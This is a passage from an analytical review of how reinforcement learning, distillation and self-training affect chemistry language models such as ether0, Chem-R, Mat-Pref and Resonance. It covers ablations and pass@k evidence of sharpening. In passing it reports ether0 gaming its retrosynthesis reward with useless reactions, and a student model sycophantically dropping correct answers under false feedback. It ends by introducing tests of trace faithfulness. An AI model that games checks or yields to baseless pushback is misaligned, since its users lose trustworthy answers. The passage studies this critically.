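Much of the final round's gain may therefore have been recovered accuracy that RL had already produced once. The team also ran the merger and the final round with and without poorly written traces in the merger's SFT data, and leaving these traces out raised test accuracy by a few percentage points.

ether0 did well against a specialised program. On reaction prediction it reached 70% after seeing 46,000 training examples. The Molecular Transformer, a much smaller network, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 patent reactions, and never exceeded 30% when the team retrained it on ether0's data. Narayanan and colleagues present this as evidence that reasoning models need less data. But ether0 started from a language model that had already read a vast amount of text, while the retrained Molecular Transformer started from nothing. The published version had also learned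 from a different collection of reactions than the one that supplied the test. The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from RL.

On tasks where the answer is a molecule or a reaction, ether0 also beat every general-purpose language model in the comparison. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how ether0 would rank today. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2%.

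To find out whether the traces helped, the team removed them from the merger data and trained a second model on the bare questions and answers, with otherwise identical settings. The model with traces did better on most tasks, but the size of the advantage varied:

| Task | Benefit from traces | Change in the traces during training |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule with a given formula; molecule with given functional groups | marked | longer, with more checking, backtracking and similar behaviour |
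| Structure from a systematic name; reaction prediction | modest | longer, but little change in behaviour |
| Solubility editing; completing a SMILES string | no clear benefit | little change |

This pattern makes sense for the formula tasks, where a model can count atoms in writing, notice that it has one oxygen too many, and try again. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that training amplifies such behaviour selectively, on tasks where structured reasoning helps. Their evidence is a correlation across a few tasks. Another language model counted passages that resembled checks or changes of plan, and this count doesn't show whether a check affected the answer.

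The experiment also doesn't show whether the traces helped during the specialists' RL. The model without traces learned from answers that the specialists had found while writing traces, so it may have gained some of the benefit indirectly.

### What distillation cost Chem-R

Chem-R allows a stricter comparison because Wang and colleagues trained versions that omit different stages. Their full recipe starts with SFT on a large collection of chemistry questions with direct answers and no traces. The model then imitates traces from Llama-3.3-70B and is finally trained with GRPO. The four versions below all went through the direct-answer stage.

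| Task | Direct answers only | Direct answers, then RL | Direct answers, then traces | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure from a systematic name | 52% | 53% | 39% | 49% |
| Molecule from a description | 43% | 43% | 35% | 42% |
| Reaction prediction | 83% | 82% | 69% | 82% |
| Retrosynthesis | 40% | 39% | 28% | 39% |
| Reagent selection | 55% | 59% | 50% | 69% |
| Reaction yield | 11% | 80% | 85% | 85% |

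On the four tasks where the model has to write out molecules, learning to write traces lowered accuracy by 8 to 14 points, and RL then brought it back to roughly its earlier level. The 13-point gain on reaction prediction restores an ability the model had before it was trained on traces, although comparing only the last two columns would suggest that RL taught the model this chemistry.

Wang and colleagues conclude that all three stages are essential. Their figures support this best for reagent selection, where the full recipe beats direct answers by 14 points and direct answers with RL by 10. The larger gain on reaction yield is weaker evidence because the direct-answer model scored only 11%, far below what guessing should achieve on a question with two possible answers. That model was probably failing to give usable answers, and RL without distilled traces corrected most of that.

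The gain from RL also depended on how often training sampled each task. Retrosynthesis accuracy rose from 28% to 33% when training sampled all tasks equally, and reached 39% when it sampled the weaker tasks more often.

Another argument for the traces is that a chemist can read them. Chemistry PhDs who assessed a sample of 50 responses rated Chem-R above ether0, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro on all six criteria, including chemical soundness. A readable explanation might well be worth having even without a gain in accuracy, if it is true, but Li and colleagues later found invented functional groups in Chem-R's traces.

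### Studies that combine the stages

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ChemDFM-R*, also found that imitating traces can do harm. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on 101 billion tokens of chemistry papers, molecules and reactions, with the functional groups labelled. They then applied SFT on chemistry instructions, followed by distillation and then RL.

Distillation and RL together lowered the model's overall score from 69.7 to 69.1 on SciKnowEval, a benchmark with 19 chemistry tasks, and raised it from 70.7 to 73.8 on ChemEval, which has 36. The score on ChemEval's molecule tasks rose more, from 68.4 to 83.5. Scores on text tasks, such as answering questions about papers, fell by two to three points on both benchmarks, and the developers note that the RL stage contained no purely textual tasks.

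A separate experiment kept the RL stage and changed what the model imitated before it:

| Imitated before RL | SciKnowEval | ChemEval |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 69.2 | 70.4 |
| traces from R1 and o3-mini | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| these traces, mixed with direct answers | 69.1 | 74.5 |
| the same mixture, with short functional-group analyses added | 69.5 | 75.8 |

RL without distillation barely changed either overall score. Imitating only the teachers' traces made the result slightly worse, and mixing in direct answers meant to preserve the model's chemical knowledge produced most of the improvement on ChemEval. The last row follows the recipe of the final ChemDFM-R, which scored 73.8 in the main comparison and 75.8 here, so differences of about two points on ChemEval mean little.

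In MolReasoner, by contrast, training on data with traces produced better descriptions of molecules than training on data without them, both after SFT and after RL. One possible reason is that MolReasoner started from a general-purpose model with no special training in chemistry. Chem-R and ChemDFM-R had already learned to answer chemistry questions directly, so learning a new way of answering could hurt their performance more.

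Repeated cycles of training make RL's share still harder to isolate. In *Logos*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write molecules from descriptions. A larger model supplied the first traces, and the small model went through SFT and GRPO. The improved model then retried the descriptions that still lacked a good trace, and the team added the outputs that gave the right molecule to the dataset and trained on it again. Over several cycles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from about 10% to 34% exact match on ChEBI-20, a standard set of molecules with descriptions. *Mol-R1* (2025), another model for this task, also alternates between SFT and RL.

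Wen and colleagues report that the largest gains came at the GRPO stage, but their ablation suggests that the distilled traces also mattered a great deal. The full method exceeded 35% on the evaluation set, while accuracy without the traces was only about 20–25%, whether the team used SFT alone or GRPO. Size also mattered, as a model with 4 billion parameters reached 56% when trained in a single pass on the dataset built up over the earlier cycles. GPT-5 scored 25% with no special training.

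### Choosing elements for a crystal

Mat-Pref gives the strongest evidence that RL can improve accuracy on problems unlike those in training. In each question, the model reads a description of a crystal and chooses an element to replace one of its components. In one example, it has to replace the strontium in strontium titanate (SrTiO₃) with barium, calcium, lead or cadmium to get the most negative formation energy. A more negative formation energy means the compound is more stable relative to its elements. The right answer is calcium, at −3.51 electronvolts per atom, narrowly ahead of barium at −3.47.

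These energies come from density functional theory, a standard way of approximating the behaviour of electrons, so the reward needs no laboratory work but inherits the errors of the calculations. Leung and colleagues accept questions where the two best options differ by as little as 0.02 electronvolts per atom, which they acknowledge is less than the method's typical uncertainty.

For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 generated traces for 7,287 training questions. It was given the correct answers but not the calculated values, and 7,130 of its traces passed the team's checks. SFT on these traces raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on familiar families of crystals from 1.1% to 44.9%. The gain was this large mostly because the original model reached its output limit before giving an answer. GRPO then used the same 7,287 questions, sampling eight outputs per question and giving each output a reward of 1 or 0. The whole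 process cost less than $50.

Three test sets measure different kinds of generalisation:

- **Familiar families:** new crystals from the eight structural families in the training data.
- **Unseen families:** garnets, halide perovskites and a phosphate-based family called NASICON, none of which appeared in training.
- **New property:** questions about band gap, which largely determines whether a material conducts electricity, for groups of crystals that had appeared in training only in questions about formation energy.

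RL improved both models on all three. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was larger on unseen families than on familiar ones. This difference comes entirely from the band-gap questions, so it doesn't mean that unfamiliar structures are easier. In the unseen families, more of these questions have answers such as aluminium or gallium, whose effects the model can estimate from size and electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons). There are only 23 band-gap questions about familiar families, and they depend more often on the subtler behaviour of transition metals. On formation energy, the trained model scored about the same in both groups, 71.2% and 69.9%.

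The gain on the new property was smaller, at 9.8 points for Qwen and 4.7 for Llama, and both models ended at 60.0%. Because the training data included 1,592 band-gap questions about other groups of crystals, this test shows whether a model can apply what it learned about band gaps to new cases, not whether it can work out band gaps from formation energies alone.

Leung and colleagues also tested whether the answers were stable. Many questions have several versions that keep the correct answer and its closest rival but change the other options. Under a lenient score, a question counts as solved if the model answers any version correctly, while a strict score requires every version to be right. The average difference between the two scores fell from 24.0 points after SFT to 14.3 after RL. Higher accuracy alone would explain part of this drop, because a model that is usually right will more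 often be right every time. Across the three test sets, the model trained with RL correctly answered 213 questions that the distilled model had got wrong, but it missed 78 that the distilled model had got right.

The study's full title says that RL improves "compositional reasoning", meaning that the model combines several chemical principles. The results show better choices on new materials, which most of the chemistry studies do not show. But the main experiments include no model trained to answer without a reasoning trace. Such a model might have done just as well by learning useful patterns, such as which elements usually form stable oxides.

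### What the starting model needs

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it never solves. *MiST* (Bran and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to argue that, in chemistry generally, RL works only if the starting model already has an appreciable probability of answering correctly, which the paper calls latent solvability. The two prerequisites are the ability to handle chemical notation such as SMILES, called symbolic competence, and some existing knowledge of the relevant chemistry. Bran and colleagues' remedy is mid-stage training, an extra round of scientific training before RL.

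Ablations in other studies fit this claim. Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B without any prior chemistry training. Accuracy stayed at 0% on reaction prediction, retrosynthesis and converting names to structures, but rose from 26% to 80% on reaction yield and from 26% to 51% on reagent selection. A model that guesses among a few options is sometimes right, which gives GRPO correct answers to reinforce, but a model that can't write the right kind of molecule produces none.

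MolReasoner also depends on an imitation stage before RL. Without it, the model's descriptions reached a BLEU-4 score of only 5.8 after RL, compared with 32.3 for the full method. ChemDFM-R did not need distillation, presumably because it had already learned so much chemistry from its 101 billion training tokens.

Chem-R's direct-answer stage taught the model both prerequisites, notation and chemical knowledge, together. When Wang and colleagues left this stage out but kept the distilled traces, RL raised reaction prediction accuracy only from 48% to 54%, far below the 82% reached with the full recipe. A lack of either prerequisite could explain the shortfall.

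It is also unclear how high the initial probability of a correct answer has to be. In the early ether0 experiment without imitation, RL started to work from a measured accuracy of 0%. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts would probably score 0% on an ordinary test, but at that rate a run with 1.3 million outputs, the size of ether0's final stage, would contain about 130 successes. Latent solvability therefore depends on the number of outputs sampled as well as on the model.

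Multiple-choice tests make it especially hard to measure. Leung and colleagues report that their distilled Qwen model gave the correct answer at least once in eight attempts for roughly 90% of questions, and they take this to mean that the model could already produce correct answers but not reliably. With four options, however, random guessing would achieve

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^8 \approx 0.90.$$

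So this figure is not evidence of hidden knowledge. A better indication is that, on familiar families, the most common of the eight answers was correct 50.6% of the time, against 44.9% for the model's single answer. RL reached 65.2%, well above what this kind of voting could achieve.

### Missing controls

The most important missing control is additional SFT in place of RL. In Mat-Pref, the model was trained once on each of the 7,130 traces during SFT. During RL, it then generated about 58,000 outputs on the same questions and learned from their scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra training of any kind. A fair test would use the same computing time for more SFT, for example with several traces per question, or for self-training, as Aneesh and colleagues did with their reaction predictor. The main ablations of Chem-R, MolReasoner and Mat-Pref include neither comparison.

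Chance differences between training runs are another problem. Leung and colleagues give confidence intervals, such as 54.8% to 74.3% for Qwen's final score on familiar families, but these reflect only the limited number of test questions. ChemDFM-R reports how much the finished model's answers vary over five runs, but not how much a second training run would differ. MolReasoner repeats its experiments with three random seeds, though its main tables give only the averages. Mat-Pref provides some reassurance because it uses two base models, and both improved on every test set.

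Comparisons with larger models are even weaker evidence of what RL adds. Leung and colleagues emphasise that their 8-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-235B, which is about thirty times as large, by more than 20 points on both familiar and unseen families. But the larger model had no training on these questions, and the small one already matched it on familiar families after SFT (44.9% against 43.8%). The comparison therefore shows mainly that training on a task helps.

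The same problem can lower a trained model's score on a test designed by another group. ether0 scored only 4% on retrosynthesis in Wang and colleagues' comparison, which required the recorded starting materials, whereas its training had also rewarded other routes. On MolReasoner's test of describing molecules in words, ether0 had a BLEU-4 score of 1.2, but every answer in its training had been a molecule or a reaction.

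## Does further training teach new chemistry or make known answers more reliable?

A model's accuracy can rise because it has learned to solve new problems or because it now consistently solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. To tell the two apart, they have the model answer each problem many times and check whether any answer is correct.

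The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, it succeeds at least once in $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Since $p$ is unknown, evaluators draw a larger number of answers, $n$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then average the following estimate over all problems:

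$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct answer, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252 \approx 0.78$. This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for $p$ would give 0.67, and this shortcut is too low on average.

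In a hypothetical test of ten reactions, a model solves each of six with probability 0.3 before training, solves a seventh with probability 0.05, and never solves the other three. After training, it solves each of the six with probability 0.8 and never solves the seventh.

| Attempts per reaction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 40.8% | 59.5% |
| 9 | 61.3% | 60.0% |
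| 64 | 69.6% | 60.0% |
| no limit | 70% | 60% |

The trained model is right far more often on its first attempt, but it solves no new reactions and can no longer solve one that the original model could. The comparison also depends on $k$: with three attempts the trained model seems able to solve more reactions, and the original model overtakes it only at nine. Saying that a model "never" solves a problem is an idealisation, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string. In practice, researchers count a problem as out of reach if none of a fixed number of samples, often 256, is correct.

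### Within the original model's reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing of curves in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models were ahead on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. In one run, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and tested it on 821 held-out questions:

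| GRPO steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By the end of training, the model was right on the first try nearly three times as often, but it could no longer solve about 40 questions that the original model could solve within 256 tries.

The original models could also solve almost every problem that the RL models solved. On AIME 2024, one RL model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved 23, including all 19 of those. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the RL model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, including all but one of the 20.

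A model can also reach the right number by luck, and this becomes more likely as $k$ grows. Yue and colleagues therefore read the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains few of the base model's successes.

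The team concludes that current RL methods stay within limits set by the starting model. In most of their comparisons, unlike with the chemistry models, the starting model had not gone through distillation. One exception, the programming model DeepCoder-14B, started from a model distilled from R1 and showed the same pattern.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the lost problems. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, which is the usual result when the model rarely solves a question. Easier questions then determine the update, which may make the model even less likely to solve the hard one.

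They looked for this effect in a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling 256 answers to each of 500 test questions before and after RL. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, but the share of questions solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) barely changed, from 97.2% to 97.0%. Before RL, the model had solved 78 questions in 65 to 128 of its attempts, and 83% of these moved into the group with the highest success rate after training. It had solved another 18 questions only one to four times, and after RL it failed every attempt at three of them.

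Those three losses are weak evidence, because chance would produce about as many. A model that answers a question correctly in 1 of 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of getting no correct answers in 256 new attempts, even if the model has not changed. The gains on moderately hard questions are much too large for chance to explain.

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that RL does more than reinforce correct answers the model already gives. When they fine-tuned the base model on its own correct answers, test accuracy rose by 0.8 points, compared with about 12 points for RL. Fine-tuning the same base model on the RL model's correct answers added 11.6 points. They infer that RL produced good solutions that were absent from the model's original output. Those solutions may instead have been present but rare. RL could still have made them more common, because it samples again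 after each update and can build on improvements that barely appear in a single batch. Either way, training a model on a fixed batch of its own answers can improve it much less than online RL does.

### What distillation adds

By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, trained to imitate R1's traces, solved more problems than its base model at every $k$ they tested. They infer that a teacher can pass on ways of reasoning that the student lacked.

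Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a teacher model's way of reasoning from the effect of its knowledge. They trained a small model on traces from a stronger one, QwQ-32B, using only questions that the small model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. This raised accuracy from 60% to 68%, but the base model caught up when given more attempts. A model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from about 800,000 R1 responses did expand the range of problems it could solve. On AIME 2025, it solved 70.0% of the problems within 256 attempts, while the base model solved 56.7% and did no better with 512.

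Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge, but their comparison is too uneven to establish this. The gap on AIME is 21 problems to 17, and the R1 student learned from at least 25 times as many examples, so the number of examples could explain the gap just as well as their content.

A very small amount of distillation can also have a large effect. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on R1's traces for 920 old AIME problems, including those with wrong answers. The resulting model beat three that other teams had trained from the same base with RL alone, using 8,000 to 57,000 problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 was 61.2%, against 50.6% for the best of the three, and its pass@8 was 82.7% against 71.3%.

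It also scored 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 34.9% for the base model. It can hardly have learned much biology or chemistry from mathematics traces, so the gain probably came from how it worked through the questions. Its answers there were about 18 times as long as the base model's. But eight attempts are too few to show how much the range of questions it could solve had grown.

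In reaction prediction, distillation teaches a student model both knowledge (the recorded products) and a style of writing about them. Based on Kim and colleagues' account, such distillation should be able to expand the range of problems the student can solve.

### Objections to a fixed ceiling

Mathematics may be a special case because language models see so much of it before RL. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained two models, called Guru, on six kinds of task. On AIME, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter model and its base crossed at $k = 64$, much as Yue and colleagues had found, but the curves for the 32-billion-parameter model and its base never crossed. On Zebra Puzzles, which are logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, RL extended the range of puzzles that both models could solve.

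Cheng and colleagues suggest that such puzzles are rare in pretraining data, so RL has more to teach. They group science with mathematics and programming, as subjects where the model already has knowledge to draw out, because RL on unrelated subjects improved performance in science too. But their science tests, GPQA and SuperGPQA, consist of general questions, and writing the product of a reaction in SMILES may be more like the puzzles. They also found that pass@k at large $k$ improved when they sampled more randomly from the trained model, and they advise against treating pass@k as a complete measure of what a model can do.

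In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind Logos) object to pass@k because it gives full credit to a base model that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. When another language model judged the traces, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL scored higher on this measure than its base model for every $K$ up to 1,024.

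This is hard to reconcile with what Yue and colleagues found when they read traces by hand, which was that the base model had a sound argument for most of the hardest problems it solved. Some of the difference may arise because the judge required traces to be complete as well as accurate, which could count against a base model that skips steps.

Wen, Liu and colleagues also give a proof that GRPO favours correct traces, even though it rewards only answers. Let $p_c$ be the probability that a trace is correct, $\alpha$ the probability of a right answer after a correct trace, and $\beta$ the probability of a right answer after a flawed one. The average reward is $\mu = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. With a large group of samples and a reward whose standard deviation is $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

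$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct trace}] = \frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{flawed trace}] = \frac{\beta - \mu}{\sigma} = -\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If a fifth of traces are correct, and correct traces lead to the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 30% of the time, the expected advantage is about 0.97 for a correct trace and about −0.24 for a flawed one. Training therefore makes correct traces more common.

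The proof assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. In chemistry, a model that completes a familiar pattern may give the right product whether the statements in its trace are true or false. In that case $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, both advantages are close to zero, and the reward hardly favours true statements over false ones.

Sharpening can also produce new abilities, according to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026). When a model must get every step of a problem right, its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. With 20 independent steps and a 60% chance at each, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 samples would almost certainly contain no correct solution. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model succeeds 12% of the time. Training has then made the whole problem solvable in practice by improving steps the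 model could already do. This matters more for a long synthesis than for a reaction that takes one familiar step.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks which problems a model gains and loses the ability to solve during RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains as training continued. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems.

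*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL helps on a problem when the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm when the model sometimes answers correctly but gives a wrong answer more often. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the ceiling to problems for which the model samples no correct answer, because they provide no training signal, and proposes a training curriculum to address this.

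*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL improved results by changing the distribution of final outputs, while the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors stayed much the same. This fits the view that further training makes known answers more reliable, at least for arithmetic.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of RL depends on how close the starting model is to solving the task. RL improves what the model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability.

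The early ether0 run without imitation, in which retrosynthesis accuracy rose from zero, might be such a case. Narayanan and colleagues present this as RL discovering a new behaviour, but they do not report pass@k for the starting model, so that model may already have solved these problems very rarely.

Whether making a rare answer common counts as new chemistry depends partly on the definition. A chemist who will look at ten suggestions benefits when a correct route goes from appearing once in 10,000 attempts to once in three. The reward is a more serious problem, because on this same task the model also learned to pass the check with useless reactions. A rise from zero therefore shows that the model learned to pass the check, which may or may not have required new chemistry.

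### Two students, one set of traces

Aneesh and colleagues tested directly for sharpening in chemistry with Resonance, a pair of reaction predictors they distilled from Kimi K3. They trained Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.8-27B to imitate the same 40,000 traces, then put each model through two rounds of self-training without further use of Kimi K3.

The first round was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The 8B student generated eight outputs for every training reaction, and the team trained it on 47,492 of the correct ones. The second round was DPO, with 16 new outputs per reaction. The team paired a random correct output with the wrong one whose molecule most resembled the recorded product, and added a loss term to keep correct outputs from becoming less likely.

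| Student | Before training | After distillation | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance-8B | 1.2% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Resonance-27B | 26.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

Without any training on this dataset, Kimi K3 scored 57.4%, GPT-6 Astra 63.0% and Claude Opus 5 78.7%. The larger student thus outscored its teacher through distillation alone, although it had the advantage of training on the same kind of patent data as the test.

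For the 8B student, distillation probably taught some chemistry. After the untrained model was shown worked examples, 89% of its finished outputs had the right format, but accuracy stayed at 1–2%, and over half of its valid answers copied the starting material. The 27B student's 53-point gain is more ambiguous. Before training, only 41% of its outputs finished within the token limit, and 54% of those gave the right product. The questions it finished were probably easier on average, but some of the gain must have come from learning to finish within the limit.

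Self-training added 11.8 points to the smaller student and almost nothing to the larger one. Aneesh and colleagues explain the contrast by how much of the training set each student could already solve after distillation, when they sampled eight answers per reaction:

| Result on the 40,000 training reactions | Resonance-8B | Resonance-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 16.6% | 85.8% |
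| Reactions solved all eight times | 0.3% | 65.5% |
| Reactions solved one to seven times | 51.5% | 31.7% |
| Reactions never solved | 48.2% | 2.8% |

The 8B student did worse here than on the test partly because its answers had a tighter length limit. DPO needs both right and wrong answers for the same reaction, and rejection sampling teaches little about a reaction the student always solves. The team shifted the larger student's data towards reactions it solved only sometimes and supplied the recorded product for those it never solved, but rejection sampling still added only 0.3 points. Between these two stages, 181 test reactions became correct and 164 became wrong.

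Aneesh and colleagues suggest measuring this failure rate after distillation to decide whether more training is worthwhile. The rate seems a sensible guide, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because the larger student still solved 12,695 reactions only some of the time. Both students had also just been trained on the recorded products of these same 40,000 reactions, so the larger student's 85.8% may include some memorised answers. It was still wrong on a fifth of unseen reactions, so new reactions might have given it more to learn from.

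Missing reagents make the smaller student's gains harder to interpret. Almost all the test prompts for reductions and oxidations, and most of those for deprotections (reactions that remove a temporary blocking group), list no reagent, so the student has to guess that the molecule changed and how. These three classes make up about 27% of the test but account for about 40% of the improvement from self-training. In these classes, the student partly learned which changes the patent dataset tends to record when the reagent is missing.

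The DPO gain also depends on a scoring choice. The standard rule accepts an answer even if the model never closed its reasoning section, which happened in 18.5% of the final 8B student's outputs. If only text after a properly closed trace counts, its three trained stages score 26.2%, 34.5% and 34.9%. Rejection sampling still improves the score, but the DPO gain shrinks to 0.4 points and is no longer statistically significant. The larger student's trained scores are the same under both rules. The team trained each configuration only once, so none of these tests measure how much results would vary between runs.

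### Nine attempts per reaction

To find out what self-training had added, Aneesh and colleagues sampled nine answers from the 8B student for each of the 5,000 test reactions. They recorded pass@k and the result of a plurality vote, which picks the most common product among the answers.

| Measure | After distillation | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 28.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
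| Vote over nine answers | 46.1% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| At least one of nine correct | 63.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% |

Single-answer accuracy rose by 12.9 points over the two rounds, but pass@9 rose by only 4.1. (The single-answer figures differ slightly from the main results because they come from separate samples.) Voting over nine answers from the distilled student, which had no self-training, also beat one answer from the fully trained student. This was true in eight of the ten reaction classes with at least 40 test examples.

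The same pattern appears in another set of samples. When the distilled student had answered a question correctly and tried again from scratch, it was right 58% of the time before DPO and 75% after. When its earlier answer was wrong, its chance of getting the question right on a new attempt stayed at about 17%.

Aneesh and colleagues conclude that self-training mainly sharpened answers the student could already reach. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't rule out that the student also learned something new. With only nine attempts, the distilled student's pass@k was still rising, from 60.3% at seven attempts to 63.8% at nine. With 256 attempts it might have caught up with the final student or overtaken it, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The totals also don't show how many reactions the student gained and how many it lost.

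Self-training also improved the result of the vote over nine answers by 7.9 points. The result should have changed little if self-training had only strengthened whichever answer was already most common. Some of the gain could come from the model being more consistent, which makes the vote less noisy, but in other cases the correct product probably went from a minority answer to the most common one. This is still sharpening, but it is more useful than making the model repeat its most common answer more often.

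Self-training did not teach the 8B student heterocycle formation, a class of reactions that build a ring containing an atom other than carbon. Even with nine attempts, the student solved at most 1.9% of these at any stage. The 27B student solved 42.7% of them in a single attempt after distillation on the same traces, so the traces contained enough for a stronger model to learn from.

Neither round was online RL, so the result may not extend to models such as ether0. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, training on a fixed batch of the model's own correct answers produced almost none of the gains from online RL. Online RL might have improved the 8B student more, on heterocycles or elsewhere, but it would have started with the same shortage of correct answers.

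### Longer traces and false feedback

If a student can find many correct products on a second or third attempt, it might also find them by thinking longer in a single attempt. Aneesh and colleagues tested this with the 8B student by adding one of three instructions to the prompt: think at length, consider alternatives, or commit to the first well-supported answer.

None of them produced a significant gain at any stage, and most lowered accuracy by up to one percentage point. After distillation, the request to think at length increased the average trace from 488 to 651 tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The drop came from answers the scorer could not parse. Among answers it could parse, accuracy was about one point higher, but this gain did not appear at later stages.

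The student probably had not learned how to use the extra space well. Before training, the student, Qwen3-8B, wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" in every trace. After distillation, only 13% of its traces contained such a phrase, close to the 11% for its teacher, Kimi K3. The teacher had been shown the product and asked for a concise explanation under fixed headings, so it had no reason to revise its reasoning in the trace. Asking the student to consider alternatives more than doubled the rate of such phrases but did not make it more accurate.

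The team then tested how readily the student changed its answers. After each first answer, they sent a second message, chosen without regard to whether the answer was right. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a neutral request to review the answer.

| Message | After distillation | After rejection sampling | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| There may be an issue with the answer | −0.3 | −0.7 | −2.1 |
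| The answer is incorrect | −3.7 | −4.1 | −9.2 |
| An evaluator marked the answer as incorrect | −3.2 | −3.7 | −8.7 |
| The answer is correct | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.4 |

The student abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage, when told they were incorrect, but only 3–6% after a neutral review. Aneesh and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user, and argue that an ideal model would ignore feedback containing no information about the reaction. That may be too strict, because a student that is wrong more than half the time has some reason to reconsider when a user says it is wrong, though this student used the feedback poorly.

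They also describe the student as increasingly fragile, because the loss more than doubled between distillation and DPO. But most of that growth occurred because a more accurate student has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If the final student had changed its answers at the same rates as the distilled one, it would still have lost about 7.6 points. The student abandoned almost the same share of its correct answers after distillation (31%) as after DPO (32%). Rejection sampling had reduced this share to 22%, but DPO undid the improvement.

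The message also led the student to correct only about 6% of its wrong answers, whereas asking the original question again from scratch corrected 17% of them. One possible reason is that the software removes the earlier trace before the second message, so the student sees only its previous answer and cannot check its reasoning for the mistake.

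## How can one test whether a trace is faithful?

All tests of faithfulness are indirect. Researchers change the prompt or the trace and see how the answer changes, take measurements inside the model, or ask readers to judge the trace. Much published work depends on whether traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers that use reasoning traces, and 217 of them made a central claim that depends on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation.

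The two most common tests are easiest to follow on a single reaction. Acetic anhydride can pass its acetyl group, `CC(=O)`, to either the nitrogen or the oxygen of 4-aminophenol:

```
4-aminophenol      Nc1ccc(O)cc1
acetic anhydride   CC(=O)OC(C)=O
paracetamol        CC(=O)Nc1ccc(O)cc1
ester              CC(=O)Oc1ccc(N)cc1
```

The nitrogen reacts more readily than the oxygen, so the main product is the painkiller paracetamol. If the oxygen reacted instead, the product would be an ester made of the same atoms. The chemistry is real, but the model responses described below for this reaction are hypothetical.

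### Planted hints

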